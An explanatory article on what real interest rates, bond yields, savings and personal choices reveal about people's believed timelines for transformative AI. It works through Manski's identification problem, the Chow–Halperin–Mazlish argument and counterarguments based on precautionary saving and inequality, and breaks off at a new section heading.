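# What interest rates, savings and personal choices reveal about believed AI timelines

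## How a price or a choice can reveal a belief

Economists and forecasters sometimes try to infer what people believe about transformative AI from what they do with their money and their lives. Transformative AI is AI that changes human life at least as much as the industrial revolution did, through very fast economic growth or through catastrophe. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving, used the term in 2016 to explain which AI work it wanted to fund. Muehlhauser's *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* reported that most newcomers took the term to mean something much smaller. To show the intended scale, it charted six measures of human wellbeing and power across recorded history, on which the industrial revolution had a far larger effect than the Black Death or either world war. The economists Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets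 Believe in Transformative AI?*, define the term more loosely as AI with a large and lasting effect on living standards, whether through what people can consume or through the risk of human extinction.

A timeline is a probability distribution over the date when transformative AI arrives. In 2016, Open Philanthropy estimated at least a 10% chance that it would arrive by 2036. Someone could hold that view and still think it will more likely than not arrive after 2060. "She expects it in five years" is therefore shorthand for where most of her probability lies.

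A revealed belief is one inferred from what someone does instead of what they say. People can state an AI timeline without facing any consequences for being wrong. A researcher may name an early date because colleagues do, or because funders like to hear it, and a member of the public may name whatever comes to mind. But a person who misjudges their savings or career lives with the mistake for decades. Andrews and Farboodi have another reason to look at behavior, which is that enthusiasm for AI might reflect a belief that it will transform the world, or only a belief that somebody will make money from it. They reason that people who take transformation seriously should act on it in many decisions about the future, and that long-term prices should then move too, even for assets unrelated to AI.

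### Why the same choice fits different beliefs

High stakes give people a motive to think carefully, but an observer still can't tell from the stakes which thought produced the choice. Economists know this difficulty well from revealed preference, a related method that infers what people want from what they choose. The method is reliable when people know what each option will bring. Manski (2004) pointed out in *Measuring Expectations* that when people have to guess, the same choices fit many combinations of wants and guesses.

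Manski uses the ultimatum game as an illustration. One player proposes how to divide a sum, say $10, and the other accepts or rejects; a rejection leaves both with nothing. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters had taken this as a sign that people care about fairness. Manski worked out the best offer for six types of proposer, pairing two sets of preferences (purely selfish, or equally concerned for both players) with three sets of expectations about which offers the other player will accept. Four of the six types offer exactly half. One of them is a selfish proposer who thinks the other player becomes steadily more likely to accept as the offer rises to $5. Under Manski's formula, an offer of $2 has a one in four chance of being accepted and leaving the proposer with $8, so it is worth $2 on average. An offer of $4 is worth $4 on average, and an offer of $5 brings a certain $5. Offering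 more than that would only leave the proposer with less. This selfish proposer therefore makes the same offer as a fair-minded one, and an observer who sees only the offer can't tell which of the two made it.

How much a person saves depends on their beliefs, their preferences (how patient they are, how much they fear poverty), constraints such as rent or pension terms, and habit. For example, Ana and Ben could each save 10% of their income even though Ana expects transformative AI in five years and Ben expects none in their lifetimes.

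A little arithmetic shows how this can happen even if the two have identical preferences. Consider only the next five years and the five after that, ignore interest, and let both people value spending logarithmically, so that each doubling of it adds the same satisfaction. Ben earns 100 now and expects to earn 80 later, when he plans to cut his hours. He wants to spend the same amount in both periods, so he saves 10 and spends 90 in each. Ana also earns 100 now. She thinks there is an even chance that money will be worthless in the later period, and that if it keeps its worth, her wages will have dropped to 35 because AI does most of her work. She therefore picks the saving *S* that maximises

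ln(100 − *S*) + ½ ln(35 + *S*),

and the answer is again 10.

Ana's beliefs are strong, but their effects on her saving offset each other, so she saves as much as Ben. If she only doubted the future of money, and expected wages of 80 like Ben, she would want to borrow 20, supposing a bank would lend it. If she only feared for her wages, she would save 32.5. Perhaps neither of them calculated any of this. If their employer's pension plan takes 10% from everyone who does not opt out, their saving shows only that they did not opt out.

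Economists call this an identification problem. The data fit more than one explanation, and more data of the same kind will not help. An observer can infer Ana's belief from her saving only by knowing her preferences, constraints and habits, or by finding a comparison that holds them fixed. Comparing the same person before and after a change of mind works well, because her patience and her pension plan have probably stayed the same. Comparing colleagues on identical contracts is less reliable. A confounder is any other cause that could have produced the choice without the belief, and inferring beliefs from conduct is mostly a matter of ruling confounders out. Guessing at someone's preferences can lead an observer to misjudge their beliefs, and the reverse can also happen. Manski showed that a researcher who wrongly assumes that students judge their likely earnings by their own ability may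 conclude from their choices that they do not care about earnings.

Manski's remedy was to ask people for their probabilities and study the answers together with their choices. This brings back the problem that people can say things they don't believe at no risk to themselves, but the problem is smaller, because a stated date and a matching change in saving are harder to dismiss together than either is alone. In a companion paper on prediction markets, Manski added that survey researchers could pay respondents for accuracy (Manski 2004, *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*). For transformative AI, the payment would be a poor incentive, because it might arrive decades later or when the respondent has no use for it.

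### Four beliefs inside one

Ana's case also shows that "believing in transformative AI" covers several separate opinions. She has views about when it will arrive, whether the outcome will be good, whether money will still matter afterwards, and whether her own job will last. These opinions affect different decisions.

People with opposite views about whether AI will turn out well can still act the same way. Andrews and Farboodi note that a claim on future money is worth nothing after human extinction, and that it could also be worth nothing in a post-scarcity economy where everyone can consume as much as they like. A pessimist and an optimist might therefore both stop paying into a pension. Other optimists expect a rich world in which ownership matters more than it does today. Caleb Maresca modelled a version of this in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*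 (2025), where people who expect AI to replace their labour save more now, because wealth will determine how much of the AI labour each household controls. So two people who expect transformative AI at the same date, and are equally confident that it will go well, can move their savings in opposite directions.

A belief about one's own job is the easiest to hold without the others. An illustrator who expects image generators to take her clients within two years has good reason to save hard and retrain, even if she thinks nothing on the scale of the industrial revolution will happen this century. Her retraining reveals a belief about illustration. Evidence of this sort is easy to collect and to mistake for evidence about timelines.

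### From one person's belief to a market price

One trader's belief, the average belief of all traders and the belief implied by a market price can differ widely from one another.

Manski's analysis of prediction markets shows how far a price can be from traders' average belief. In 2002 traders could buy a contract that paid a dollar if Saddam Hussein lost power in Iraq by the following June. At the start of October it cost 75 cents, which newspaper readers would take to mean a 75% chance. The analysis assumes that each trader has a fixed sum to bet and stakes all of it on whichever side looks underpriced, and that rich and poor traders hold the same spread of opinions. The price then settles where it equals the share of traders who think the event is likelier than the price implies. A price of 75 cents therefore shows only that three quarters of the traders put the chance above 75%. Their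 average belief could be anywhere from about 56%, if those traders put the chance just above 75% and the rest thought the event impossible, to about 94%, if those traders were certain and the rest put the chance just under 75%.

Defenders of prediction markets had two answers to Manski. Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz showed in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* that, under a broad class of assumptions, the price usually lies close to the average belief, so Manski's extremes are possible but unusual. The Marginal Revolution blog post *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004) argued that defenders had claimed only that prices predict well, not that they equal the average belief, and that Manski had offered no better way of pooling what people know. Both answers are persuasive for a contract that pays ordinary dollars within the year, but prices that depend on transformative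 AI have two further complications.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish's 2023 essay *AGI and the EMH*, which started much of the current debate, describes asset prices as roughly an average of investors' beliefs, weighted by wealth. One large pension fund whose managers have never considered AI timelines therefore counts for more in that average than ten thousand AI engineers with short timelines and ordinary savings.

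The other complication is marginal utility, the value to a person of one more unit of spending, which falls as the person gets richer. Suppose a contract that pays a dollar only if AI has made everyone enormously rich sells for four cents. Buyers may think the chance is 4% and expect to value that dollar as they would value one today, or they may think the chance is 40% and expect to be so rich that a dollar is worth a tenth as much to them. A contract that paid out on human extinction would sell for nothing, however likely buyers thought extinction was. *Misspecified Recovery* (Borovička, Hansen and Scheinkman, 2014) shows that, in general, the price of a claim on some outcome is the probability of that outcome multiplied by a discount factor specific to it, and that price data alone cannot separate the two. Anyone who infers a probability from a price has therefore made an assumption about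 the discount factor, such as how fast the value of a dollar falls as people get richer, and if that assumption is wrong, the inferred probability will be wrong too.

The usual reason to trust prices is the efficient market hypothesis, which claims that prices already reflect the available information, so nobody can reliably use that information to beat the market. A trader who learns that an asset is too cheap buys it for profit, and such buying pushes up the price until the asset is no longer a bargain. The traders who know most have the most to gain, so a few of them with enough money can correct a price that the majority has wrong. Chow and colleagues treat the hypothesis as a reasonable starting point but allow exceptions. Manski is more skeptical, noting that the formal proofs assume traders who begin with the same view of the world and differ only in what they have since observed.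 That assumption fits opinion about transformative AI badly, because well-informed people disagree from the start about what kind of event it would be.

### Bonds, yields and real interest rates

The prices that matter most in this debate are those of government bonds. A bond is a loan that the lender can sell to someone else. Its payments are fixed, so a buyer who pays less earns a higher return. For example, a bond that pays $100 in a year's time returns about 5.3% if bought for $95 and about 11.1% if bought for $90. The yield is the yearly return a buyer earns by paying today's price and holding the bond to the end, and it falls when the price rises. Traders count changes in yield in basis points, each one hundredth of a percentage point.

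The real interest rate is the interest rate minus expected inflation, so it measures how much more a saver can expect to buy. Real rates used to be hard to observe because expected inflation is a belief, but inflation-linked bonds made it easier. In the US, these are Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS), which the government sells for terms of 5, 10 and 30 years. It adjusts the principal, the sum it owes, in line with consumer prices and pays a fixed rate of interest on the adjusted sum, as the US Treasury's *Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS)* explains. If prices have risen by 3% since the sale, the principal of a $1,000 bond has risen to $1,030. Because this adjustment protects the buyer against inflation, the yield on TIPS is a real interest rate.

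In early December 2026, the ordinary ten-year Treasury bond yielded 5.07% and its inflation-protected counterpart (TIPS) yielded 2.91%, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026). The gap of about 2.2 percentage points is only a rough measure of the inflation that investors expect because, as Chow and colleagues acknowledge, TIPS yields also depend on how easily investors can resell the bonds and on the extra return they demand for taking risk.

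Enna (2026), in *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%*, compared two sales of the same bond. The Treasury first sold this 30-year TIPS in February 2026 at a real yield of 2.473%. When it sold more in August, buyers paid only about $88.32 for each $100 of principal, and the yield was 2.973%, an increase of 50 basis points. The promised payments had not changed, but investors wanted more compensation for lending their money for three decades. Enna attributed this to inflation from the war in Iran and to heavy borrowing by the government and companies. Such factors are confounders for any attempt to attribute the increase to AI.

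Beliefs about AI are harder to infer from share prices than from safe bond prices, because a share price moves when investors change their minds about either a company's profits or the value of future money. A safe bond's payments are fixed, so only the second can move its price. Chow and colleagues add in an appendix that high share prices for AI companies could reflect only hopes of a good outcome, because a catastrophe would wipe out the shares. They prefer the long-term real interest rate because, they argue, expectations of explosive growth and expectations of extinction would both push it up.

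## Why fast growth or extinction should raise real interest rates

The essay that Chow, Halperin and Mazlish posted in January 2023 argues from three premises:

1. If investors expected transformative AI within the next few decades, long-term real interest rates would be high today, whether they expected explosive growth or human extinction.
2. Long-term real interest rates are not high.
3. Bond prices reflect what well-informed people know about the future.

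Anyone who accepts all three should conclude that transformative AI will probably not arrive in the next few decades. The authors allow one way to avoid this conclusion, which is to deny that bond prices are well informed. Markets would then be making an enormous mistake, and people who knew better could profit by betting that rates will rise. A reader can also trust the markets but doubt that rates would respond as the authors expect. The authors concede that nobody can fully separate these two doubts, a problem the economist Eugene Fama described in 1970. Showing that a price is wrong requires a theory of the right price, and that theory may be wrong instead.

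Real interest rates were low when the essay appeared. The American 30-year real rate had averaged 0.7% during 2022 and ended the year at 1.6%. In autumn 2021, the British government had sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a real yield of −2.4%, so buyers accepted a yearly loss of purchasing power until it matured.

The authors support their trust in markets with two examples. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded, share traders seem to have worked out which supplier was at fault before anyone had released definitive information. And in 1954, after the US announced its hydrogen bomb tests, the economist Armen Alchian noticed that the shares of lithium producers had risen by 461% while those of other metal producers had stayed flat. He inferred, correctly, that the bombs used lithium. In both cases, somebody already knew the answer, and traders did not have to wait decades to be proved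 right. Neither condition holds for a 30-year bond whose value depends on a technology that does not exist yet.

One reader replied on the Effective Altruism Forum, where the essay appeared, that most traders have never assigned a probability to transformative AI, so there are no estimates for the price to combine. Another answered that this hardly matters, because if timelines are short, traders who have never thought about AI are missing out on as much money as those who thought about it and got it wrong, and people look for ways to make money.

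### Consumption smoothing

The claim that rates would rise rests on consumption smoothing, which means shifting spending between years so that an extra dollar is worth about as much in each. Suppose Clara spends 100 this year and expects, thanks to AI, to spend 200 next year. If she values spending logarithmically, an extra dollar will be worth half as much to her next year. She would therefore want two dollars back for each one she lends, which is an interest rate of 100%. At any lower rate she would rather borrow.

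Now suppose that Clara expects to spend 100 in both years, but thinks there is an even chance that humanity will be extinct by next year. If she lends a dollar, there is only a 50% chance that anyone will be around to collect it, so she again wants two dollars back, and her break-even interest rate is again 100%. Chow and colleagues make the same argument from the borrower's side. Someone who thinks there is an even chance they will be dead when a $10 loan is due can promise to repay $20 and expect to repay only $10 on average.

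Clara alone can't move the market rate, but if most people share her outlook, nearly everyone wants to borrow and hardly anyone wants to lend. They can't all spend more today, because next year's goods don't exist yet. The interest rate therefore rises until people are content to spend only what the economy can supply this year.

This reasoning applies to long-term rates. Over a year or two, high real rates often go with low growth, because central banks raise interest rates to slow an overheating economy.

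### The rate formula

Clara's break-even calculation leads to a general formula. Let *C*₀ be consumption this year and *C*₁ consumption next year, and suppose that the value of an extra dollar falls in proportion to *C* raised to the power −γ. A bond that pays one inflation-adjusted dollar next year is then worth

*q* = e^(−ρ − δ) × E[(*C*₁/*C*₀)^(−γ)]

today, where E stands for the average over all the futures that investors consider possible. If the logarithm of consumption growth follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, that average equals e^(−γμ + ½γ²σ²). The interest rate is −ln *q*, so

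*r* = ρ + δ + γμ − ½γ²σ².

The symbols have these meanings:

- *r* is the real interest rate, compounded continuously.
- ρ is impatience, the rate at which people discount the future merely because it is later.
- δ is the yearly risk of death, which here means the extinction of everyone at once. For small risks it is almost the same as the yearly probability.
- γ is aversion to uneven consumption. When γ is 1, doubling a person's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar; when γ is 2, the value falls to a quarter.
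- μ is mean log growth, which is 0.020 for growth of 2% a year and 0.262 for growth of 30%.
- σ is uncertainty about growth.

*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023), the paper that grew out of the essay, gives the same formula with 1/σ in place of γ. It defines transformative AI as technology that either pushes world economic growth above 30% a year or kills everyone.

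The table below sets ρ at 1% and converts the results to ordinary yearly interest rates. The first three rows use a σ of 0.02.

| What investors expect | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of 2% | 3.0% | 5.0% |
| Growth of 30% | 31.3% | 70.6% |
| Growth of 2% and a 10% yearly risk of extinction | 14.4% | 16.7% |
| Growth averaging 26%, but with σ = 0.40 | 8.3% | −1.0% |

With γ at 1, the first two rows reproduce the essay's main example, in which increasing growth from 2% to 30% raises the real interest rate from 3% to 31%. Real rates in the essay's data never went above 5%.

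The size of the jump depends heavily on γ, whose value economists have not settled. The paper cites a usual range of about 0.5 to 5. If people were certain of 30% growth, those values would imply real rates from 15% to about 275%. Even 15% is three times the highest rate in the data, so the argument holds without a precise γ.

The argument that expected growth raises interest rates requires investors to be fairly confident about that growth. In the last row of the table, they expect a boom on average but fear that their own consumption might fall, in which case a safe dollar would be especially valuable to them. With γ at 2, that fear outweighs the expected boom, and the interest rate drops below zero.

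Chow and colleagues also checked whether the result depends on assuming that one household represents everyone. They looked at models in which people face income risks they cannot insure against, and at models in which generations overlap. A higher risk of extinction raises the real rate in all of them. Higher growth does too, provided that it makes an extra dollar less valuable. That condition might fail if, for example, people cared only about how their spending compared with their neighbours'.

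### Why a long bond moves less than one might expect

Nobody is certain that growth will reach 30%, so the practical question is how much a probability of transformative AI adds to the interest rate. Suppose investors see an even chance of it within 30 years. In the essay's example, the rate is 31% with AI and 3% without. A bond buyer sets the price by averaging what the final payment would be worth in each possible future, and the yield follows from that price. The resulting 30-year yield is far below 17%, the simple average of the two rates.

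Andrews and Farboodi set this out in general terms. The price of a safe bond that pays one unit of consumption in *T* years is the average of *M*, where *M* is what that unit would be worth in today's terms in each possible future. *M* is zero in any future where money has lost all its value, whether through extinction or abundance. If transformative AI arrives within *T* years with probability *p*, and a dollar is then worthless, a fraction *p* of the possible futures contributes nothing to the price. The bond loses exactly that fraction of its value:

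price with AI = (1 − *p*) × price without AI.

The yearly yield, compounded continuously, is −ln(price)/*T*. The possibility of AI therefore raises it by

−ln(1 − *p*)/*T*.

Over 30 years, a *p* of 10% adds about 0.35 percentage points to the yield, 50% adds 2.3 points and 90% adds 7.7 points. A *p* of 50% would therefore raise a 3% yield to a little over 5%, not to 17%.

The yield rises most for a given *p* if a dollar is worth nothing after AI arrives, because it cannot be worth less than that. The rise could be larger only if investors' expectations for the futures without AI also changed. If a dollar keeps some of its value after AI arrives, the rise is smaller.

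The limit is close to the results of a more detailed model by Chow and colleagues. In their model, the economy grows by 1.8% a year until transformative AI arrives, which has some probability of happening each year. There is then a 15% chance that humanity dies out and an 85% chance that growth jumps to 30%. With ρ at 1% and γ at 1, the real rate without any prospect of AI is 2.8% at every horizon. Their main case uses a timeline from Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecast transformative AI by comparing trends in computing power with estimates of the brain's computing power. They smoothed her timeline into a 2% yearly chance until 2030, then 3%, then 4% from 2037. The resulting 30-year real rate is 5.9%. The table compares their results for five timelines with the limiting formula.

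| Chance of transformative AI | Chance within 30 years | Rise in the 30-year rate, essay's model | Rise in the limiting case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 16% | 0.5 points | 0.6 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 31% | 1.1 points | 1.2 points |
| 45% by 2043 (Cotra) | 63% | 3.1 points | 3.4 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 88% | 6.5 points | 6.9 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 98% | 13.0 points | 13.9 points |

The two columns of results nearly agree because 30% growth soon makes an extra dollar worth very little to people. After ten years of it, they are nearly 14 times as rich, and with γ at 1 an extra dollar is worth a fourteenth of what it was. For a bond that matures long after AI arrives, the effect is similar to that of extinction. This is also why the odds of a catastrophe hardly mattered in the authors' calculations. Raising the chance that AI would be fatal from 0% to 100% only increased the 30-year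 rate from 5.8% to 6.3%.

Long yields are therefore much better evidence against very short timelines than against moderate ones. If investors thought that transformative AI had an even chance of arriving in each five-year period, the 30-year rate would be about 13 percentage points higher, which would be obvious. But a 26% chance of its arriving within 30 years adds at most one point. The American 30-year real rate rose by about two points during 2022 alone, which the authors attribute to inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy. A one-point rise caused by expectations about AI could go unnoticed in a change that large.

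An observer also needs to know what the yield would have been without AI. The essay's model put that figure at 2.8% when the actual rate was 1.6%, and the authors acknowledge that simple models tend to overshoot. They therefore rely on the difference between the modelled rates with and without AI. That difference is a sensible guide to how much a change in beliefs should move the yield, but it is less useful for judging how much belief in transformative AI today's yield already reflects, because a 1.2-point error in the no-AI rate is as large as the effect of about a 30% chance of transformative AI within 30 years.

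Yields on shorter-term bonds are more sensitive to the chance that transformative AI arrives early. An even chance of arrival within ten years could raise a ten-year yield by up to 6.9 percentage points. The same chance spread over 30 years could raise a 30-year yield by at most a third as much. Yields across all maturities are therefore better evidence of expected timing than the yield at any one maturity.

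### Evidence from past growth

If the theory is right, real interest rates should be higher where and when people expect faster growth. Several earlier studies found a weak link or none, which Chow and colleagues blame on how those studies measured real rates. To get a real rate from an ordinary bond, researchers have to subtract expected inflation from its yield, and many estimated expected inflation from past inflation. In September 2023 that method would have put American inflation for the following year at 3.7%, when professional forecasters expected 2.7%. An error of one percentage point in expected inflation causes an equal error in the real rate, which is large compared with most differences in growth between rich countries.

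Their first test avoids the problem by using inflation-linked bonds from four countries: Britain since 1985, Canada since 1991, Australia since 1995 and the US since 1999. They recorded the real rate on the last trading day of each year and compared it with economic growth over the next 10, 15 or 20 years. Higher rates were followed by faster growth over all three periods. When they fitted a line to the ten-year data, the American rate of 1.6% at the end of 2022 corresponded to growth of 2.6% a year over the next decade, and the British rate of −0.2% to growth of 0.7%. They warned that this exercise took the data "far too seriously".

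The warning is fair, because growth from 2000 to 2020 is nearly the same as growth from 2001 to 2021, so data points from neighbouring years are not independent. US yield data start in 1999 and growth figures end in 2022, which leaves only about four 20-year periods, and these overlap almost entirely. Growth in the four countries also tends to rise and fall together. Populations aged over these decades too, which could have lowered both growth and interest rates even if investors' expectations had no effect.

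For a broader test, the authors used surveys by Consensus Economics, which asks professional forecasters for their ten-year expectations of growth and inflation. The surveys cover 89 countries over about 30 years, so they could compare real rates with what forecasters expected at the time instead of what happened afterwards. Where a country had no inflation-linked bonds, they subtracted the surveyed inflation forecast from the yield on its ordinary bonds. Because investors demand high yields from governments that might not repay, they also tried to remove the effect of default risk, using the price of insurance against default.

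In the countries with inflation-linked bonds, each extra percentage point of expected growth was associated with a real rate about 0.6 points higher. In the larger sample, which includes many emerging economies, the figure was only about 0.2. The authors trust comparisons of changes more, because if they consistently misjudge a country's default risk, their estimate of its real rate will be wrong, but their estimate of how that rate changes may still be roughly right. They compared changes in expected growth with changes in real rates between consecutive surveys, over two years and over five years. All 12 comparisons showed a positive relationship, ranging from 0.23 to 0.99 points of interest for each point of growth and averaging 0.53.

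In the comparisons of changes, however, expected growth explained only 1% to 10% of the variation in real rates. The best fit came from changes in expected consumption over five years, which the authors find encouraging because short-term noise matters least over that period. The results support the direction of the effect but also show that most movements in real rates have other causes.

They planned a third test, using patents, to show that growth expectations cause changes in rates rather than merely accompany them. When a company wins a patent that investors find valuable, its share price jumps, and economists can use such jumps to find moments when the outlook for technology improved for reasons unrelated to interest rates. In the November 2023 draft, the section on patents had no results and was marked as in progress. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates* (2025),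 a later version, still states in its abstract that higher growth expectations cause higher long-term rates, but bases this on the data from many countries. Andrews and Farboodi describe the June 2026 version more cautiously, as showing that medium-term real rates are correlated with both expected and actual growth.

All of this evidence comes from growth rates of a few percent. The authors also dropped cases in which expected growth changed by more than half a percentage point between two surveys, or the real rate by more than three points, because they suspected errors in the data. (Including these cases did not reverse any result, and most results stayed statistically significant.) Investors who became sure of 30% growth would raise their expectations by about 28 points, more than 50 times the largest change the authors kept.

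Using their average estimate of 0.53 for γ in the rate formula, certain growth of 30% would bring a real rate of about 16%, roughly half the essay's headline figure. That rate is still far outside the range of the data. But the calculation assumes that the value of an extra dollar keeps falling at the same pace as people become ten or a hundred times richer, which has never been tested in any country's bond market.

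There is still a reasonable case for extrapolating. Consumption smoothing does not depend on growth being slow, and the authors argue that a boom on this scale would outweigh ageing, monetary policy and everything else that makes ordinary data hard to interpret. These arguments make a large rise in rates plausible, but they can't establish its size. The authors called for studies of countries with much larger swings in growth, such as China and the fast-growing economies of East Asia, if someone could find reliable real rates for them.

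There is even less evidence on extinction. The authors found essentially no studies of how real interest rates respond to extinction risk, so they relied on research into how individuals save and invest when they expect to die early.

### What Halperin concluded in 2026

Three years after the essay, Basil Halperin still defended the argument but called it "a simple gut check" in the Mercatus Center interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (31 March 2026). The 30-year real rate was then 2.75%, which he said was the highest in 20 or 25 years but still within historical norms. He concluded that investors did not expect 30% growth within five or ten years, and perhaps not within 20.

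Halperin also said that growth of 5% a year would be astounding but hard to detect in bond yields. On the estimates above, going from growth of 2.5% to 5% would add about 1.3 points to the real rate if γ is 0.53, and about 2.5 points if γ is 1. Halperin estimated that long-term rates had already risen by more than either amount, about 3.5 points, since the depths of the pandemic, probably because of monetary policy and the fight against inflation.

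In the same interview, Halperin accepted a second way for AI to raise interest rates, which the 2023 essay had left aside. Companies that build data centres have to borrow, and they compete with other borrowers for funds. He mentioned a bond of about $27 billion that Meta had issued, and thought such borrowing was probably pushing rates up already. This strengthens the prediction that an AI boom would come with high rates. But it also makes a rise in rates harder to interpret, because a company may borrow for a data centre it expects to pay for itself even if growth stays ordinary.

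Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) cite the argument in discussing how AI might affect the natural rate, the short-term real interest rate that economists expect once temporary shocks have passed. Federal Reserve policymakers have also discussed how AI might affect that rate.

Halperin said more about his own beliefs in *Basil Halperin*, an episode of the podcast hosted by the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin. Benzell had once dismissed the essay as "so dumb", because he could imagine AI taking over most jobs while interest rates stayed low. He changed his mind when Halperin explained that the argument applies only to 30% growth or extinction. Fradkin was harder to persuade. He thought investors would see many outcomes between those extremes and might save more as a precaution. He also doubted that interest rates would give early warning, because spending on data centres and energy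 would have made 30% growth obvious by the time enough investors expected it. Halperin replied that capital takes time to build, so rates could still move first.

Benzell then pressed Halperin to say how much a given rise in rates would change his probability of transformative AI within five years. Halperin declined, saying he was not there to turn market prices into probabilities, but he said another rise of one percentage point would leave him "pretty surprised and interested".

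His own timeline draws mostly on other evidence, such as the growing length of the software tasks AI models can complete. He gave a 10% to 15% chance of "things getting really crazy" before 2030, and a 50% to 80% chance of something happening between 2035 and 2050. Even the lower ends of those ranges add up to a 60% chance by 2050. If investors agreed with him, and if he means growth or catastrophe on the scale his paper describes, the limiting formula would add about three percentage points to the 30-year real rate. That rate was 2.6% when he spoke, so either investors expect transformative AI later than he does, or something else is holding the rate down.

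## Why transformative AI might leave rates flat or push them down

The rate formula treats the whole economy as one household. That household shares in all the growth, buys bonds that are certain to pay, saves only to spend later, and benefits less from each extra dollar as it gets richer. Economists who drop one of these assumptions have found cases in which long-term real rates stay flat or fall even though investors expect fast growth, and one case in which rates rise further than Chow and colleagues predict.

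### Saving against a personal loss

People save more when the future looks risky, which economists call precautionary saving, because a dollar is worth most to them if things go badly. The last term of the rate formula accounts for this by lowering the rate as growth becomes less certain. But that term measures uncertainty about total consumption, and a single worker's prospects can be much less certain than the economy's.

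Suppose Clara, who values spending logarithmically and is not impatient, spends 100 this year. Because of AI, she sees a four in five chance of spending 130 next year and a one in five chance of losing her job and spending only 50. Her expected spending is 114. If she were sure of 114, she would want 14% interest before she lent anything. But given the risk, an extra dollar next year will be worth either 0.77 times or twice what it is worth now, which averages 1.015 times. She would therefore lend a dollar even if she got only 98.5 cents back, a real interest rate of about −1.5%. If γ were 2, she would accept 79 cents back.

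Suppose everybody has the same prospects as Clara, and exactly one person in five will lose out. The economy is then certain to grow by 14%, and putting that figure into the formula gives a rate of 14%, but the actual rate would be −1.5%. If people had insured one another by agreeing in advance that the winners would compensate the losers, everyone could count on 114 and the rate would return to 14%. In practice, unemployment insurance covers only months of lost wages, and hardly anyone can insure the earnings of a whole career.

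Ding and Jiang (2026), in *Wealth Inequality and Safe Asset Demand*, describe an extreme case unrelated to AI. When people face a high enough chance of falling into extreme poverty, there is no limit to what they will pay for an asset whose value doesn't depend on their personal misfortunes, even if the economy as a whole has no growth and no uncertainty. PIMCO's *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates* applies a milder version of this argument to bonds. PIMCO thinks AI may lower the natural rate over the medium term by increasing precautionary saving, even if AI eventually raises growth.

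Even when Chow and colleagues allowed for uninsurable income risk, their result still depended on growth making an extra dollar less valuable. AI brings Clara the growth and the risk together, so on average an extra dollar becomes slightly more valuable to her instead.

There is some evidence against an economy-wide precautionary effect. Andrews and Farboodi studied falling yields around the release of new AI models and concluded that changes in uncertainty about consumption growth did not appear to be the cause. But their model has a single representative household, so it leaves out workers who fear for their own jobs while the economy booms.

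### When owners gain and workers lose

Clara does not know whether she will be among the losers, but many people could make a good guess. Someone who lives on wages and owns no shares has more to fear from automation than someone who owns part of an AI company. Caleb Maresca built a second model around this difference in 2026, and Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* reprinted the abstract. In his model, growth rises from 2% to 11%, but the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. With a single household and γ at 1, the same increase in growth would raise the safe rate from 3% to about 12%. The equity premium in Maresca's model, the extra return investors expect from shares over safe bonds, rises from 6% to more than 20%. Bond yields fall slightly at every maturity, even if AI spreads very quickly.

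Blockworks' *AI could send interest rates higher* quotes the paper's explanation, which is that workers without access to risky assets save desperately to protect their purchasing power. They can buy only safe assets, so their savings push the safe rate down.

A small example shows what this result depends on. Workers spend 60 this year and owners spend 40. Next year, AI will cut workers' spending to 54 and double owners' spending to 80, raising total spending by 34%. Everyone is certain of this, has logarithmic utility from spending, and is not impatient. Before the news about AI, everyone expected 2% growth and the interest rate was 2%.

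The workers now want to save for a poorer year and would accept a rate as low as −10%. The owners want to spend some of their future wealth early and would pay up to 100% to borrow. If the two groups can lend to each other freely, the owners borrow about 9.9 from the workers and the rate settles at 34%. That is the rate the formula gives for total spending, so inequality has not changed it.

The rate falls only if something stops the owners from borrowing. If they can borrow an amount *B*, the workers' budget gives an interest rate of 54/(60 − 2*B*) − 1:

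| The most that owners can borrow | Safe interest rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | −10% |
| 3 | 0% |
| 3.5 | 1.9% |
| 6 | 12.5% |
| As much as they want (about 9.9) | 34% |

With a limit of 3, average consumption rises by a third while the safe rate falls from 2% to zero. But if the owners can borrow a little over 3.5, only about a third of what they would like, the rate is higher than it was before the news. (A rate of −10% would probably not last in any case, because workers could stockpile goods instead of buying bonds.)

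Lenders may refuse to accept uncertain AI profits as collateral. Owners may also avoid borrowing because those profits are so risky that debt could ruin them. If the safe rate is near zero and the equity premium is above 20%, there must be a large obstacle of this kind, since borrowing at the safe rate to invest in stocks would otherwise be very attractive.

Halperin disagrees. In the Mercatus Center interview, he said that growth above 10% "would certainly push up interest rates a lot". The borrowing he described for data centres supports his view, because it lets the owners of AI spend savers' money now and repay it from later profits. Large technology companies can evidently borrow tens of billions of dollars this way, but it is unknown whether they could do so on the scale of an economy growing by 11% a year.

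Government transfers would weaken the mechanism too, because workers who expected a share of the gains would have less reason to save. Halperin hoped that very fast growth would produce a large enough "bonanza" for institutions to give some of it to everyone, but had no clear picture of how this would happen.

Workers could also protect themselves by buying AI shares. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026), which AI agents wrote except for its preface, models investors whom AI might displace. They pay high prices for AI shares because the shares would do well if that happened. The protection is incomplete because they can't buy privately held AI capital. If Chen is right, Maresca's workers would put some of their money into AI shares instead of safe assets, which would weaken the downward pressure on bond yields.

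Farboodi has considered a similar explanation for why yields fell around model releases. She told MIT Sloan that the results would fit a world in which AI benefits heavily invested entrepreneurs at the expense of the average person, but that she and Andrews had no specific evidence for it.

### A race for wealth that raises rates

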